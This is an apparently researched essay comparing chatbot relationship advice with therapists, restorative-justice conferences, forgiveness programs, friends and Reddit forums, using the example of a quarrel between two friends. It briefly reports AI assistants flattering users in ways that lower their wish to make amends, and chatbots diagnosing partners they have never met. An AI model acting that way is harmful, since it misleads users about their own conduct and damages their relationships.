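Hale and Gratch acknowledge that results from disputes between a person and an AI may not apply to disputes between two people. GPT-4o had no hurt feelings toward the seller and no reason to remember the dispute the next day, and the two sides had no relationship to restore. Friends such as Ruth and Dan could settle every issue between them and still end the friendship.

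The two sides could bargain over apologies, among other things, but the paper does not report how often anyone apologized. In one message, the AI mediator suggested that the buyer post a brief apology and the seller remove a review in return. A deal like that might end a dispute over a jersey, but Dan would probably want Ruth to be sorry whether or not she got anything for it.

### Do these uses offset the harm from flattery?

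These results are hard to compare with the harms found for sycophantic advice. The difference in threats after practice with Rehearsal, a *d* of about 0.7, is much larger than the fall of about 0.25 in repair intention after the approving live chat in the *Science* paper. But the live-chat study measured whether people felt they should make amends in a quarrel of their own, while the Rehearsal study measured how people argued in someone else's quarrel, minutes after training and with instructions to resolve it.

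Rehearsal does have better evidence about behavior, because the researchers counted what people wrote to another person. The mediation experiment also recorded behavior, but participants were writing to a machine. Both studies used staged conflicts, so no real relationships were at stake. Amanda's users did have real relationships at stake, but the evidence came only from their own reports, as in the three-week trial of a flattering assistant. The drafting studies mostly asked people to judge imaginary senders. Hohenstein and colleagues observed real messages between two people, but neither person had anything to apologize for.

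Like the research on flattery, these studies didn't measure whether a chatbot's influence changed whether people received apologies they were owed. The same person could also experience both the benefits and the harms. Flattery seems to affect whether people think they owe anything, which the participants in Rehearsal didn't have to decide. The closest measure was how often they conceded a point by changing their initial position, and the two groups did not differ significantly on it. If a chatbot had already convinced Ruth that Dan was being unreasonable, practice might only make her more tactful when she asks him to apologize.

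## What therapists, counselors and mediators change

Researchers have followed some clients of therapists, counselors or mediators for five years, but the evidence is uneven. A therapist who sees one partner alone is the closest human parallel to Ruth's chatbot, and the evidence about such therapists comes mostly from clients' memories. The better trials tested help for both people or for the person who was hurt, and few recorded whether anyone apologized.

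### Therapists who hear only one partner

William Doherty and Steven Harris, who study families at the University of Minnesota, surveyed people who had taken relationship problems to an individual therapist. They asked whether the therapist had suggested that the partner would never change, had a mental disorder or had bad motives. They also asked whether the therapist had called the relationship doomed or beyond repair, or said that a breakup was the best option. Many clients recalled such statements, and those who recalled more of them reported worse outcomes for the relationship and left therapy sooner (summarized in Doherty, Harris and Mussa, 2024, *Relationship Undermining in Couple Therapy*).

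Like some therapists, chatbots sometimes diagnose a partner they have never met, although a therapist can suggest that the partner come to the next session. Claude told one user that their partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, and other users came away believing that a partner "is clearly a narcissist".

For the 2024 study, Doherty and colleagues asked similar questions of people whose therapist had met both partners. In 2018 and 2019, they used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 270 people who were or had been in couple therapy.

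| What the therapist did | Clients who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Said the partners were incompatible | 11% |
| Said they could not help the couple | 10% |
| Suggested the relationship was probably beyond repair | 10% |
| Said divorce or separation was the best or most realistic option | 10% |
| Told one partner that the other had a personality problem | 14% |
| Proposed individual therapy instead of couple therapy | 28% |

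In total, 40% recalled at least one of these. That figure depends heavily on the last row, the proposal of separate sessions, which is a different kind of statement from the rest. Doherty and colleagues think that a therapist who proposes separate sessions is telling the couple that they can't be helped together. That may often be true, but a therapist might also propose them because one partner is severely depressed or afraid of the other. The published figures imply that a large share of clients, between about 18% and 29%, recalled at least one of the other five statements.

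Clients who recalled more kinds of statement were more likely to have separated. The paper puts the increase in the odds at 38% for each additional kind, but its own regression coefficient of 0.377 implies a larger one:

e^0.377 ≈ 1.46, or 46%.

The 95% interval for the increase in the odds of separation runs from about 15% to 84%. If 20 of every 100 clients who recalled no such statement had separated, a 46% increase in the odds would mean that about 27 of every 100 who recalled one had separated.

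This doesn't show that the therapists' words ended any relationships. Clients were recalling conversations that may have happened years earlier, and someone whose marriage failed may remember the gloomy remarks best. A therapist may also have said a marriage was failing because it already was. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that such remarks rarely help even when accurate. They also point out that a separation is not always bad. Their analysis would count leaving a violent partner the same way as giving up on a good marriage after a bad month.

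Transcripts would avoid the memory problem. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviewed ten studies in which observers had coded what therapists said in individual sessions. Supportive and exploratory statements tended to go with better results, and controlling or challenging ones with worse results. But those results were the patients' symptoms and their bond with the therapist. If Ruth's therapist told her that she had let Dan down, she might feel worse and like the therapist less. Both results would then look worse, even if she called Dan and they made up. Therapists may also challenge patients more when treatment is already going badly.

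### Couple therapy after five years

A couple therapist hears both partners' accounts, usually in the same room. In a trial led by the psychologist Andrew Christensen and reported by Medical Xpress (2010), distressed couples received either traditional couple therapy or a newer "integrative" kind, which puts more weight on accepting each other's differences. Both groups also read a self-help book. When therapy ended, about two-thirds of the couples had improved by a clinically significant amount. Five years later, about half had. Integrative therapy did significantly better over the first two years of follow-up, but its advantage was modest and did not last.

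Results at the end of therapy would have shown the higher success rate, and results at two years would have favored one therapy over the other. The chatbot trials that included any follow-up ended it after two or three weeks.

Both groups received help, as in the trial of the relationship chatbot Amanda, so we can't tell from the results how many couples would have improved without it. We also can't tell from a couple's overall improvement how they handled any particular quarrel, because two people can be happier together after one of them apologizes or after they agree to stop discussing the subject they argue about.

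Christensen's couples were in a research trial, where therapists are usually carefully trained and supervised. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Treatment-as-Usual Couple Therapy for Military Veterans* studied ordinary practice in two US veterans' medical centers. Eighteen months after therapy ended, 238 people were more satisfied with their relationships than before it began (*d* = 0.59). This *d* compares the same people at two times, so it includes any change that would have happened without therapy. It isn't comparable to the *d* of 0.25 from the live chat with a flattering or disapproving assistant, which compared two randomly assigned groups.

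### Twenty-one minutes of writing

Some couples may need much less than a course of therapy. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel, Slotter and colleagues, 2013) followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second round on, they also described their most significant recent disagreement and rated how much it upset them.

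After the first year, the researchers randomly assigned half of the couples to spend an extra seven minutes, on three occasions, writing about how a neutral person who wants the best for everyone would see that disagreement. Amanda later failed to outperform this exercise.

The comparison couples also wrote factual accounts of their disagreements, so describing a quarrel can't explain the difference between the groups. The difference must have come from the extra writing, or perhaps from the reminders about it that the researchers emailed between rounds.

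Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year it went on falling among the comparison couples but held steady among those who did the exercise. The effect was small in absolute terms. On a combined scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation, quality had been dropping by 0.06 points every four months, and the exercise offset 0.05 of that. Over the three remaining intervals, this adds up to

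3 × 0.05 = 0.15 points.

That is a good result for a 21-minute exercise. It prevented a decline but did not make marriages better, and Finkel and colleagues say this might not be enough for couples who are already unhappy. The couples who did the exercise also became less upset about their disagreements over time, which seems to explain at least part of the benefit.

All of these results come from the spouses' own ratings. The researchers did not observe whether couples argued differently, though they suspect there was less tit-for-tat. They did collect an unusual record of what spouses did in real disagreements, which comes to 1,440 short descriptions if all 240 people wrote all six. The paper reports how angry people were about these disagreements but not how many ended in an apology.

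A chatbot could easily give Ruth the same exercise. But in this trial both spouses wrote, and Finkel and colleagues leave open whether the exercise would work if only one did. Ruth might come to see the wedding as a fair-minded stranger would, while Dan still saw it from his own side, as someone whose friend didn't turn up.

### Forgiveness programs

Forgiveness programs usually help the person who was hurt, so Dan would be the client. One of the most studied is REACH, devised by the psychologist Everett Worthington. Its five steps are to recall the hurt, empathize with the person who caused it, offer forgiveness as an altruistic gift, commit to it, and hold on to it when doubts return.

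In a 2014 meta-analysis, Worthington, Nathaniel Wade and two colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies of such programs. According to Worthington's website, *REACH Forgiveness*, they found that people became about 0.1 standard deviations more forgiving for each hour of treatment. After they adjusted for treatment time, no program did better than another. Nobody had randomly assigned the hours, so longer programs could also have differed in other ways, such as attracting more committed participants.

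Most of these programs needed a trained leader. *International REACH forgiveness intervention* (Ho, Worthington and colleagues, 2024) tested a workbook that people could complete alone in two or three hours. The trial included 4,598 adults in Colombia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Africa and Ukraine, each of whom had someone to forgive. In pilot research, mostly at the same sites, the offender was most often a friend, a partner or a relative. Half of the adults received the workbook immediately and the other half two weeks later. The table shows the difference between the groups, in standard deviations, at the end of those two weeks, before the second group received it. The sample statements come from an earlier version of the paper.

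| Outcome | Sample statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgiveness | "I'll make him or her pay" | −0.53 |
| Decision to forgive | "I have decided to forgive him or her" | +0.47 |
| General tendency to forgive | "I am a forgiving person" | +0.39 |
| Forbearance | "I don't take others' faults to heart" | +0.34 |
| Flourishing | (questions on happiness, health, relationships and money) | +0.27 |
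| Depression | "Feeling no interest in things" | −0.22 |
| Anxiety | "Nervousness or shakiness inside" | −0.21 |

The fall in unforgiveness is equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 18 to 90, on which people started at around 51. At 0.1 standard deviations an hour, a workbook of this length should have produced an effect of 0.2 to 0.3, so 0.53 is surprisingly large. The exercises may have been well chosen. But participants rated their own forgiveness knowing whether they had done the workbook, which teaches the benefits of forgiving, and some probably gave the answer it had led them toward.

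People on the waiting list also became less unforgiving over the two weeks, by 0.16 standard deviations, without having seen the workbook. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed that change to the workbook too. A similar change over time could explain some of the improvement among the veterans and the people who used Amanda or did the writing exercise.

The gains in forgiveness were still there after four weeks. By then everyone had received the workbook, so the trial can't show how much of the lasting change came from it.

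None of the seven outcomes was reconciliation. The main scale combines three motives toward the offender: wanting revenge, wanting to avoid them and wishing them well. A participant could score much better by giving up all thought of revenge while still keeping their distance. The offenders took no part, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine the effects on other people.

They define forgiveness as replacing ill will with goodwill, which a person can do without restoring the relationship and whether or not the offender is sorry. They had good reason to separate forgiveness from reconciliation, because the distinction matters a great deal to anyone whose offender is dangerous. But it also means that a program could succeed without changing anything for Ruth. Dan might finish the workbook, stop wishing her ill and never call, and she would have no way to know that he had forgiven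 her.

Some studies have also measured behavior. Worthington, Berry and colleagues (2014) trained some couples in forgiveness and reconciliation and others in communication and conflict resolution, and had observers code how partners behaved. Untrained couples' behavior got worse over time, while trained couples' behavior did not change. The type of training made no difference, so the result gives no reason to think that the focus on forgiveness produced the effect.

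### When offenders meet their victims

Criminologists have come closer than anyone else in this field to measuring repair from the recipient's side, by studying restorative justice conferences, in which an offender and the person they harmed meet face to face. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviews ten randomized trials in Australia, the United States and England, with about 1,880 offenders and 734 interviewed victims. The crimes included burglary, robbery and serious assault.

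A trained facilitator, often a police officer, first talks to each side separately and asks if they are willing to meet. At the conference, everyone sits in a circle, including relatives and friends. The offender describes what they did. The victim and the others describe the harm it caused before the group discusses how the offender might repair it. The facilitator writes down the agreement, the offender signs it, and the facilitator files it with a court, the police or another body that can encourage the offender to comply.

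Nobody in a conference is supposed to trade anything for an apology, whereas a mediator negotiates between two sides who may never meet, often over compensation. The AI mediator's proposal in the basketball jersey dispute, to exchange an apology for the removal of a bad review, was closer to mediation.

In all ten trials, both sides agreed to meet before their case was randomly assigned to a conference or to the usual process, such as court. Strang and colleagues report that victims assigned to a conference were more likely to receive an apology and to consider it sincere. They were also less inclined to want revenge, had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and were more satisfied with how their case was handled (*d* = 0.33).

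The apologies in these trials were actual repair behavior. They came from people who had done wrong, and the people they had wronged reported them to the researchers. None of the chatbot studies has as good a measure.

The comparison favors conferences, because an offender in court may never get a chance to speak to the victim. Part of the difference in apologies presumably comes from putting the two people in the same room and inviting the offender to make amends. Some offenders also had something to gain by seeming sorry, because several trials held the conference after a guilty plea but before sentencing, and others used it in place of prosecution. Victims in the conference group still found the apologies they received more sincere than victims in the comparison group did, which counts against the idea that offenders were only pretending. But a victim can believe an apology is sincere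 and still not accept it, and the review's main measures don't include forgiveness or any later relationship between victim and offender.

Offenders assigned to conferences had slightly fewer convictions over the next two years (*d* = −0.155), and nine of the ten trials pointed in that direction. The Indianapolis trial counted arrests instead. Only around 80% of the offenders assigned to a conference actually had one, but the analysis included all of them, which keeps the comparison fair while diluting the effect. If the conference made no difference to those who never attended, the effect on those who did was about

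0.155 / 0.80 ≈ 0.19.

The reduction was in the number of convictions. The independent researchers who evaluated the seven English trials also counted how many offenders were convicted at all, and found an effect of similar size that was not statistically significant.

Sherman, one of the reviewers, wrote the original designs and grant proposals for all ten trials, and he and fellow reviewer Strang directed the operation of the seven in England. However, independent researchers collected and analyzed the outcomes in eight of the ten. The one trial in which conferences seemed to increase crime was also among the reviewers' own, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding unfavorable results.

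### Why a chatbot's users are different

The offenders in these trials had already accepted responsibility. Ruth has not, and she asked the chatbot whether she should. The trials show what can happen after someone admits a wrong, but not how to bring a person to admit it, which is the step where flattery seems to do harm.

The victims had also agreed to take part. Two earlier trials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, assigned cases to conferences before asking for consent, and more than half of those cases did not go ahead as assigned. Strang and colleagues left these trials out of their review because they wanted to know how conferences affect people who are willing to hold them. That is reasonable for a court deciding whether to offer conferences. But the refusals in Bethlehem are at least as informative as the ten trials that recruited volunteers about what would happen if every chatbot suggested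 that its users sit down with the other person.

Couple therapy also depends on willingness. Both partners have to attend, in some cases for 26 sessions, and people who will do that probably want the relationship to last. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may want that too, or may just want to hear that the other person is being childish.

Hearing both sides changes what an adviser can know. In a conference, Dan would describe the morning of the wedding himself, and Ruth would have to listen. In couple therapy, he could interrupt when she left out the poem. But a second account doesn't guarantee balanced advice. Some couple therapists apparently told one partner that the other had a personality problem. Doherty and colleagues suspect that therapists become pessimistic when they lack the skills to handle two conflicting stories, and that they sometimes adopt the story of the partner who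 has lost more hope.

Therapists also meet their clients again. If Ruth's apology went badly, she could tell her therapist the following week and get help deciding what to do next. With a chatbot, she would have to choose to return and report what happened. Therapists also have professional duties, and in the United States a licensed therapist can lose their license for serious misconduct. But those duties don't show that a therapist is competent with couples. Most American training programs in mental health don't require coursework or supervised practice in couple therapy, although a survey in the 1990s found that 80% of therapists in private practice were treating couples.

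It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, because the trials tested each program as a whole. None of them, for example, randomly assigned people to have the same therapist hear one side or both.

Two of the least intensive programs did without most of these features. The couples in Finkel's study and the people who used the REACH workbook had no therapist and nobody to check up on them in person, and the workbook didn't involve the other party at all. A chatbot could already offer either exercise, but neither directly asks the writer whether they owe somebody an apology, which was Ruth's question.

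## What friends and online forums change

Ruth would probably tell her sister or a friend about the wedding before she told any professional. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) cites research in which people shared 80–95% of their emotional experiences, almost always with someone close to them. A friend can validate Ruth's feelings by saying that anyone would be hurt by two weeks of silence, or reframe the event by suggesting that Dan may be too upset to know what to write. People appreciate validation, but in several experiments reframing did more to reduce their distress. The effect of either on the quarrel itself is less clear.

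### Sympathy and a different view

Nils and Rimé had 89 psychology students each bring someone close to them, usually a friend, to a laboratory. The guest watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told some students to be sympathetic and others to stay detached. They had also told half of each group to reframe the film, for instance by pointing out that the footage of animals had helped to close the markets where it was shot. Two days later, 81 of the guests returned and watched the film again.

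The table shows the guests' average ratings without and then with each kind of response.

| Outcome | Reframing | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, just after the talk (1–10) | 7.10 → 6.17 | 6.23 → 7.01 |
| Upset by the film, two days later (1–10) | 7.08 → 5.70 | No significant effect |
| Closeness to the listener, just after the talk (1–7) | No significant effect | 5.95 → 6.46 |
| Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1–7) | No significant effect | 3.96 → 4.51 (not quite significant) |

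Sympathy made people feel closer to their friend but more upset, and both effects had disappeared two days later. Reframing still helped at that point, with a *d* of about 0.6. Yet people who had received sympathy tended to rate the conversation higher.

A friend may be able to offer both sympathy and reframing. The effect of reframing did not significantly depend on whether the listener was also sympathetic, although a study of this size could easily miss such a difference. Even the detached listeners who reframed the film were told to say that the guest's emotions were normal and legitimate, so their reframing included some validation.

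Two studies suggest that written support helps more when it encourages people to see a problem differently. In *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2019), Lee, Kross and colleagues had people discuss a bad experience in an online chat. People prompted to look at it from a broader perspective felt better and had a greater sense of closure than people prompted to go over the upsetting details. They also more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (2014), Batenburg and Das compared replies that reframed a problem, replies that offered emotional support and no reply. Among people who had written about their feelings, only the reframing reply reduced distress, although people liked the emotional support.

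But feeling better is a doubtful goal for someone who owes an apology. The people who watched the film had done nothing wrong, whereas part of Ruth's distress may be guilt, which could prompt her to write to Dan. If her sister reframes the wedding as one evening in a long friendship, Ruth might feel better and see less need to apologize. Reframing seems more likely to help repair the friendship if it includes Dan's point of view.

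### Friends who take sides

A friend who validates Ruth's hurt may also validate her anger at Dan. In *Validation of Negativity*, Lemay, Ryan and colleagues (2020) examined this in seven studies of people who told someone close to them about a conflict with a third person. Confidants who felt close to the speaker wanted to be supportive, so they tended to agree with the speaker's negative view of the opponent. Speakers took this agreement as a sign of understanding and wanted to keep confiding in them. They also judged the opponent more harshly, became less willing to forgive and felt less committed to the relationship.

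Three of the seven studies were experiments, so it is harder to attribute the whole pattern to bitter people choosing like-minded friends. The pattern closely resembles the problem with sycophantic chatbots, because in both cases people return to an adviser who makes reconciliation less likely. It also supports Meng's objection in *Science* that humans are sycophantic too.

But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a flattering assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more. This may be because friends and chatbots affirm different things. A loyal friend may tell Ruth that Dan is being childish, while a flattering chatbot may mostly tell her that she made a reasonable choice. Lemay and colleagues measured willingness to forgive an opponent rather than to apologize to one, so their outcomes also differ from those of the *Science* experiments. Ruth may need to forgive as well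 as apologize, because she feels wronged by the silence.

In The Conversation's *The dark side of supportive relationships*, Lemay and Michele Gelfand suggest first offering empathy and a chance to vent, then helping the person think about the conflict objectively and accept that both sides usually share some blame. Nils and Rimé's results give some support for combining the two steps, though venting itself made people in their experiment feel no better.

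The kind of response people seek from a listener also matters. *Forgiveness and the Pursuit of Communication Goals in Transgression Discourses* reports two experiments. In the first, people who had been mistreated told someone about it after being instructed to seek either sympathy or objectivity. Those who sought objectivity gave less negative accounts and were more forgiving, and a week later they blamed the offender less. In the second, the listeners received the instructions. Those who tried to be sympathetic generally affirmed the victim's complaints and became less forgiving of an offender they had only heard about. The results supported only some of the predictions, but they suggest that Ruth could get better advice from the same sister by asking, "What am I missing?"

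### What Dan's friends could do

Comments from Dan's own friends could also affect how he receives an apology. In *The Mediating Role of Perceptual Validation in the Repentance–Forgiveness Process*, Struthers, Santelli and Eaton (2006) found that an apology confirms to victims that they understood the event correctly, particularly when it acknowledges the offense and the harm. This confirmation seemed to explain at least part of why victims forgave more after an apology. In their second study, victims were also more forgiving when a third party acknowledged the offense.

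This seems to contradict Lemay and colleagues, who found that support from a confidant made people less forgiving. The findings may differ because of what the third party confirms. If Dan's wife says, "She promised to read, and she let you down," he no longer has to argue that he had a reason to be hurt. But saying "Ruth was never a real friend" gives him a reason to end the friendship. Neither set of studies compared these two kinds of comment directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

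Friends are also poor substitutes for the person who did wrong. *Beyond need satisfaction* describes two role-playing experiments, one of them about quarrels between roommates. Both were based on the idea that victims need to regain a sense of power and offenders need to feel morally accepted. When messages that met these needs came from a neutral third party, they did little to restore trust and therefore little to bring about reconciliation. Dan's wife might make him more willing to forgive Ruth, but she can't show him that Ruth will keep her next promise.

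### Friends' support and whether couples last

Friends may also help just by being available. Medical Xpress' *Couples weather bickering* (2017) reports a study of married people by Elizabeth Keneski, Lisa Neff and a colleague at the University of Texas at Austin. Everyday marital conflict was associated with changes in cortisol, a stress hormone, except among people who were satisfied with the friends and relatives they could talk to. The quality of these relationships mattered much more than their number.

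This is a correlation, and people who get along well with their friends may also handle marital conflict better. It also doesn't show what the friends said. They could have lowered stress by listening, changing the subject or agreeing with complaints about the spouse.

Studies of whether couples last longer when their friends approve have a more serious problem, reverse causation. Friends may disapprove because they can see that a relationship is failing, or because one partner, already thinking of leaving, has told them only about its problems. Their disapproval would then come before the breakup without causing it. Measuring friends' opinions months in advance doesn't solve this, because relationships often start to fail long before they end. Researchers can adjust for how happy the couple was at the start, but friends may know things that a questionnaire misses. Researchers can't randomly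 assign friends' real opinions, but they can randomly assign what a friend says in one conversation, as Nils and Rimé did, and could then follow the couple.

### Verdicts and update posts

Forums seem to let researchers follow people for longer, because some posters return weeks later with an update. A researcher could collect posts from r/AmITheAsshole, note each verdict, and use the updates to count how many posters apologized, but the count would be hard to interpret.

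Forum verdicts depend on the facts of the quarrel, which also affect whether people apologize and reconcile. Suppose people whose verdict was YTA (at fault) reconciled less often than people whose verdict was NTA (not at fault). The verdict might have discouraged them, but they may also have done worse things that were harder to forgive. When researchers count apologies, the same problem could make YTA verdicts seem to prompt apologies that would have happened anyway. Someone who includes an unflattering detail in their post, and so gets a YTA verdict, may already have been close to admitting fault.

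A researcher could instead compare posts where the leading YTA and NTA comments had almost the same number of votes when the forum assigned its verdict. A few votes would then decide the label, so it would be close to randomly assigned. But the posters could read both comments whichever one won, so the label might have little effect on them.

The second problem is that posters choose whether to write an update. Suppose 100 posters apologize and 40 of them reconcile with the other person. If 30% of those who reconcile post an update but only 10% of the others do, 12 updates will report a reconciliation and 6 will not. Two-thirds of the updates would then report a reconciliation, although it happened in only 40% of cases. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because a dramatic argument makes a better story than a quiet reconciliation. Posters who ignored the forum's advice may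 prefer not to return and say so. Even if every poster wrote an update, researchers would have only the posters' side of what happened.

On r/relationship_advice, where people describe problems with partners and others, a researcher could count how often commenters recommend leaving. A high count wouldn't necessarily mean that commenters gave up on relationships too quickly, since people in happy relationships have little reason to post. The researcher also couldn't tell from the count how many posters left, or how many would have left anyway.

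### A field experiment with bots

People also step into conflicts without being asked. In *Third Parties, Violence, and Conflict Resolution*, researchers coded security-camera footage of 42 aggressive incidents in public places, involving 312 people. Bystanders tried to calm things down more often than they made them worse, particularly in larger groups. It is harder to tell from the footage whether they helped, since they may have been more willing to approach people who were already calming down.

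In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) used software to search new Reddit comments for personal insults between November 2019 and April 2020. When the software found one, it randomly assigned the writer to receive a reply from a bot or no reply. The bot picked one of 35 replies that the researchers, not a chatbot, had written. The researchers then counted insults over the following week. The analysis covers 2,708 people who received a reply and 21,048 who did not.

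The experiment measured escalation from what people wrote to each other, which avoided the problems of self-reports. However, software identified the insults, and it made mistakes. In a test where half the comments were insults, 88% of the comments that the main classifier flagged were real insults, and it caught 60% of the real ones. Insults are much rarer on Reddit as a whole, so a larger share of the comments flagged there were probably false alarms. To reduce these, the researchers also required a flagged comment to contain an insulting word aimed at "you".

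Overall, the replies did not reduce insults. People who received a reply were about as likely to insult someone in the next week as people who did not (their odds were 1.3% higher, which was not significant). They posted 1.17 to 1.28 insults on average, depending on the type of reply, compared with 1.14 for people who received none.

The paper's more favorable conclusion applies only to frequent insulters. In a model of how many insults people posted, a reply multiplied the expected number by 1.064 for someone with no insults in the previous month, and by a further 0.987 for each percentage point of their earlier comments that were insults. The replies therefore reduced the expected number only if the share of insults was above

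ln(1.064) / −ln(0.987) ≈ 4.7%.

Below that, the model predicts slightly more insults after a reply.

Hemphill and colleagues also compared seven types of reply. The table applies their models to someone whose comments in the previous month were 10% insults. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

| Type of reply | Number of insults, compared with no reply | Insults as a share of comments |
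|---|---|---|
| No reply | – | 3.4% |
| Appreciating something about the discussion | 22% fewer | 2.6% |
| Confronting ("stop fighting in here") | 22% fewer | 4.4% |
| Proposing a compromise | 8% fewer | 5.2% |
| Avoiding ("abandon thread") | 6% fewer (not significant) | 2.6% |
| Apologizing | No clear difference | 8.1% |
| Posting a meme | 21% more | 3.0% |
| Smoothing ("do you need a hug?") | 33% more | 1.5% |

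Only appreciative replies did clearly better than not replying on both measures. One such reply thanked people for discussing opposing views and asked them to keep it friendly. But for people with almost no history of insults, the same model predicts about a third more insults after an appreciative reply. The two measures often disagree, partly because the first model covers only people who insulted someone again. Each type of reply went to only 258 to 509 people, and Hemphill and colleagues say they did not set out to formally test individual strategies. Appreciation is worth testing again, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

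Upvotes were a poor guide to which replies worked. Memes received the most, narrowly ahead of avoidance, but frequent insulters who received a meme went on to post more insults.

Apologies did worst on the second measure, more than doubling the predicted share of insults. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that an apology on someone else's behalf fails because the person who broke the norm doesn't have to do anything to repair the relationship. That may be right, but the replies were hardly apologies. One began "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark", which admits no fault, and the bot addressed the person who had posted the insult, not the person who had received it. The experiment therefore shows that expressing regret to an aggressor may not calm them down, but it didn't test how Dan would react if Ruth's sister told him that Ruth was sorry.

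### Reddit's best answers against a chatbot's

If friends tend to take sides and forum replies are unpredictable, a chatbot might give better advice than either. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with comments on r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, they took the most upvoted comment, another highly rated comment and an answer from each model. The judges were 161 online workers, with jobs such as teacher, therapist, fitness coach or human resources officer, who did not know where any answer came from. The researchers call them experts but concede that some may not be.

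The judges ranked answers from both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above even the most upvoted comments. The gap grew when they ranked the answers by long-term benefit, imagining that someone had followed the advice for several months. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy. The judges thought the models' answers were AI-written far more often than they thought so of the human comments, but they still preferred the models' answers.

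Length may explain part of this preference. In a follow-up study, the most upvoted comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's answers averaged 191. A model also revised some of the human comments without feedback, making them nearly three times as long (317 words on average), and 49 new judges ranked these first overall. Those it revised using the earlier judges' feedback stayed short, at 120 words, and ranked last. Longer answers can be more useful, but judges may also reward the appearance of effort.

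The study measured the quality of advice that nobody followed, so the judges' ranking for long-term benefit was an untested prediction. The topic, procrastination, also limits what the results imply about quarrels. A person who asks how to stop procrastinating has already admitted the problem, and there is usually no other side of the story to hear. The judges could assess that advice from the post alone, but to assess an answer to Ruth they would also have needed to hear from Dan.

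## When an apology or a reconciliation is the right outcome

A chatbot that leads more users to apologize is not necessarily giving better advice. An apology would probably help Ruth, because people tend to forgive those who apologize. But some users have done nothing wrong, some have reason to fear the other person, and some want to apologize mainly to make a complaint go away.

### What an apology achieves

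Fehr, Gelfand and Nag (2010), in *The Road to Forgiveness*, pooled 175 studies with 26,006 participants and found a correlation of 0.42 between apology and forgiveness. Of the 22 factors they examined, this was among the strongest, along with the victim's empathy for the offender (0.51) and the offender's intent (−0.49). If half of the victims had received an apology, a correlation of 0.42 would be equivalent to

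*d* = 2 × 0.42 / √(1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.93.

That is a large effect, but the apology may not have produced all of it. Offenders may apologize more readily for minor wrongs, and a victim who has already forgiven the offender may remember the apology as better than it was.

An experiment with an actual insult avoids these problems. In *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) had about 970 people write an essay in an online group, then gave them insulting feedback that seemed to come from another member. A randomly chosen half received an apology with an offer of compensation, and they forgave more than the other half. The effect was about twice as large when the insult came from a stranger as when it came from someone the participant had just got to know. Even after the insult, participants still valued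 a partner they had got to know, so the apology had less to restore.

The researchers also asked 399 participants whether they would rather continue with the person who had insulted them or with someone who hadn't. This choice is closer to reconciliation than a rating is. The paper's model codes no apology as −1 and an apology as +1, with a coefficient of 0.138, so an apology multiplied the odds of choosing the offender by

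e^(2 × 0.138) ≈ 1.32.

The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.71. These people had all just met, so the result is weak evidence about an old friendship like Ruth and Dan's.

Studies that ask people to imagine an apology may exaggerate its effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* describes experiments led by David De Cremer in which people behaved more trustingly when they imagined receiving an apology than when they actually received one.

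The wording of an apology also matters, but experiments typically compare only "I'm sorry" with no apology (Fehr and Gelfand, 2010). *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) tested six parts of an apology: expressing regret, explaining what went wrong, admitting responsibility, declaring repentance, offering to repair the damage and asking for forgiveness. In two studies, 755 people read about a job applicant who had once filed an incorrect tax return for a client. They rated apologies with more parts as more effective. Admitting responsibility mattered most and asking for forgiveness least. Nobody had wronged these participants, so their ratings measure how convincing an apology sounds more than whether a victim would forgive.

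Interviews with people who stayed with an unfaithful partner suggest the same thing. In *Staying Together After Infidelity*, many described an apology as "necessary but not sufficient", and one said her husband's apology helped only once he could take responsibility for what he had done.

Ruth would therefore do better to write "I promised to read, and I let you down" than "Please forgive me". Making amends may matter even more than apologizing. In *Apology and Restitution*, people imagined being the victim of a burglary, and both an apology and restitution made them less unforgiving. Restitution had the larger effect, according to the editorial *Understanding the Processes Associated With Forgiveness*. Ruth can't give Dan his wedding day back, but she could give up a weekend to help him move. A count of apologies would not include that.

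### When forgiving does harm

Counting reconciliations has a different problem, because forgiving can be bad for the person who forgives. In *The Doormat Effect*, Luchies, Finkel and colleagues (2010) asked 247 students to imagine that a romantic partner had told a mutual friend their most private secrets. The table shows how much self-respect the students expected to have afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

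| What the partner did next | If they forgave | If they did not forgive |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the mistake, apologized and tried hard to make up for it | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| None of these | 3.34 | 4.50 |

Only the difference in the bottom row was significant. The students were predicting their feelings, and some may have answered with how they thought a self-respecting person should feel.

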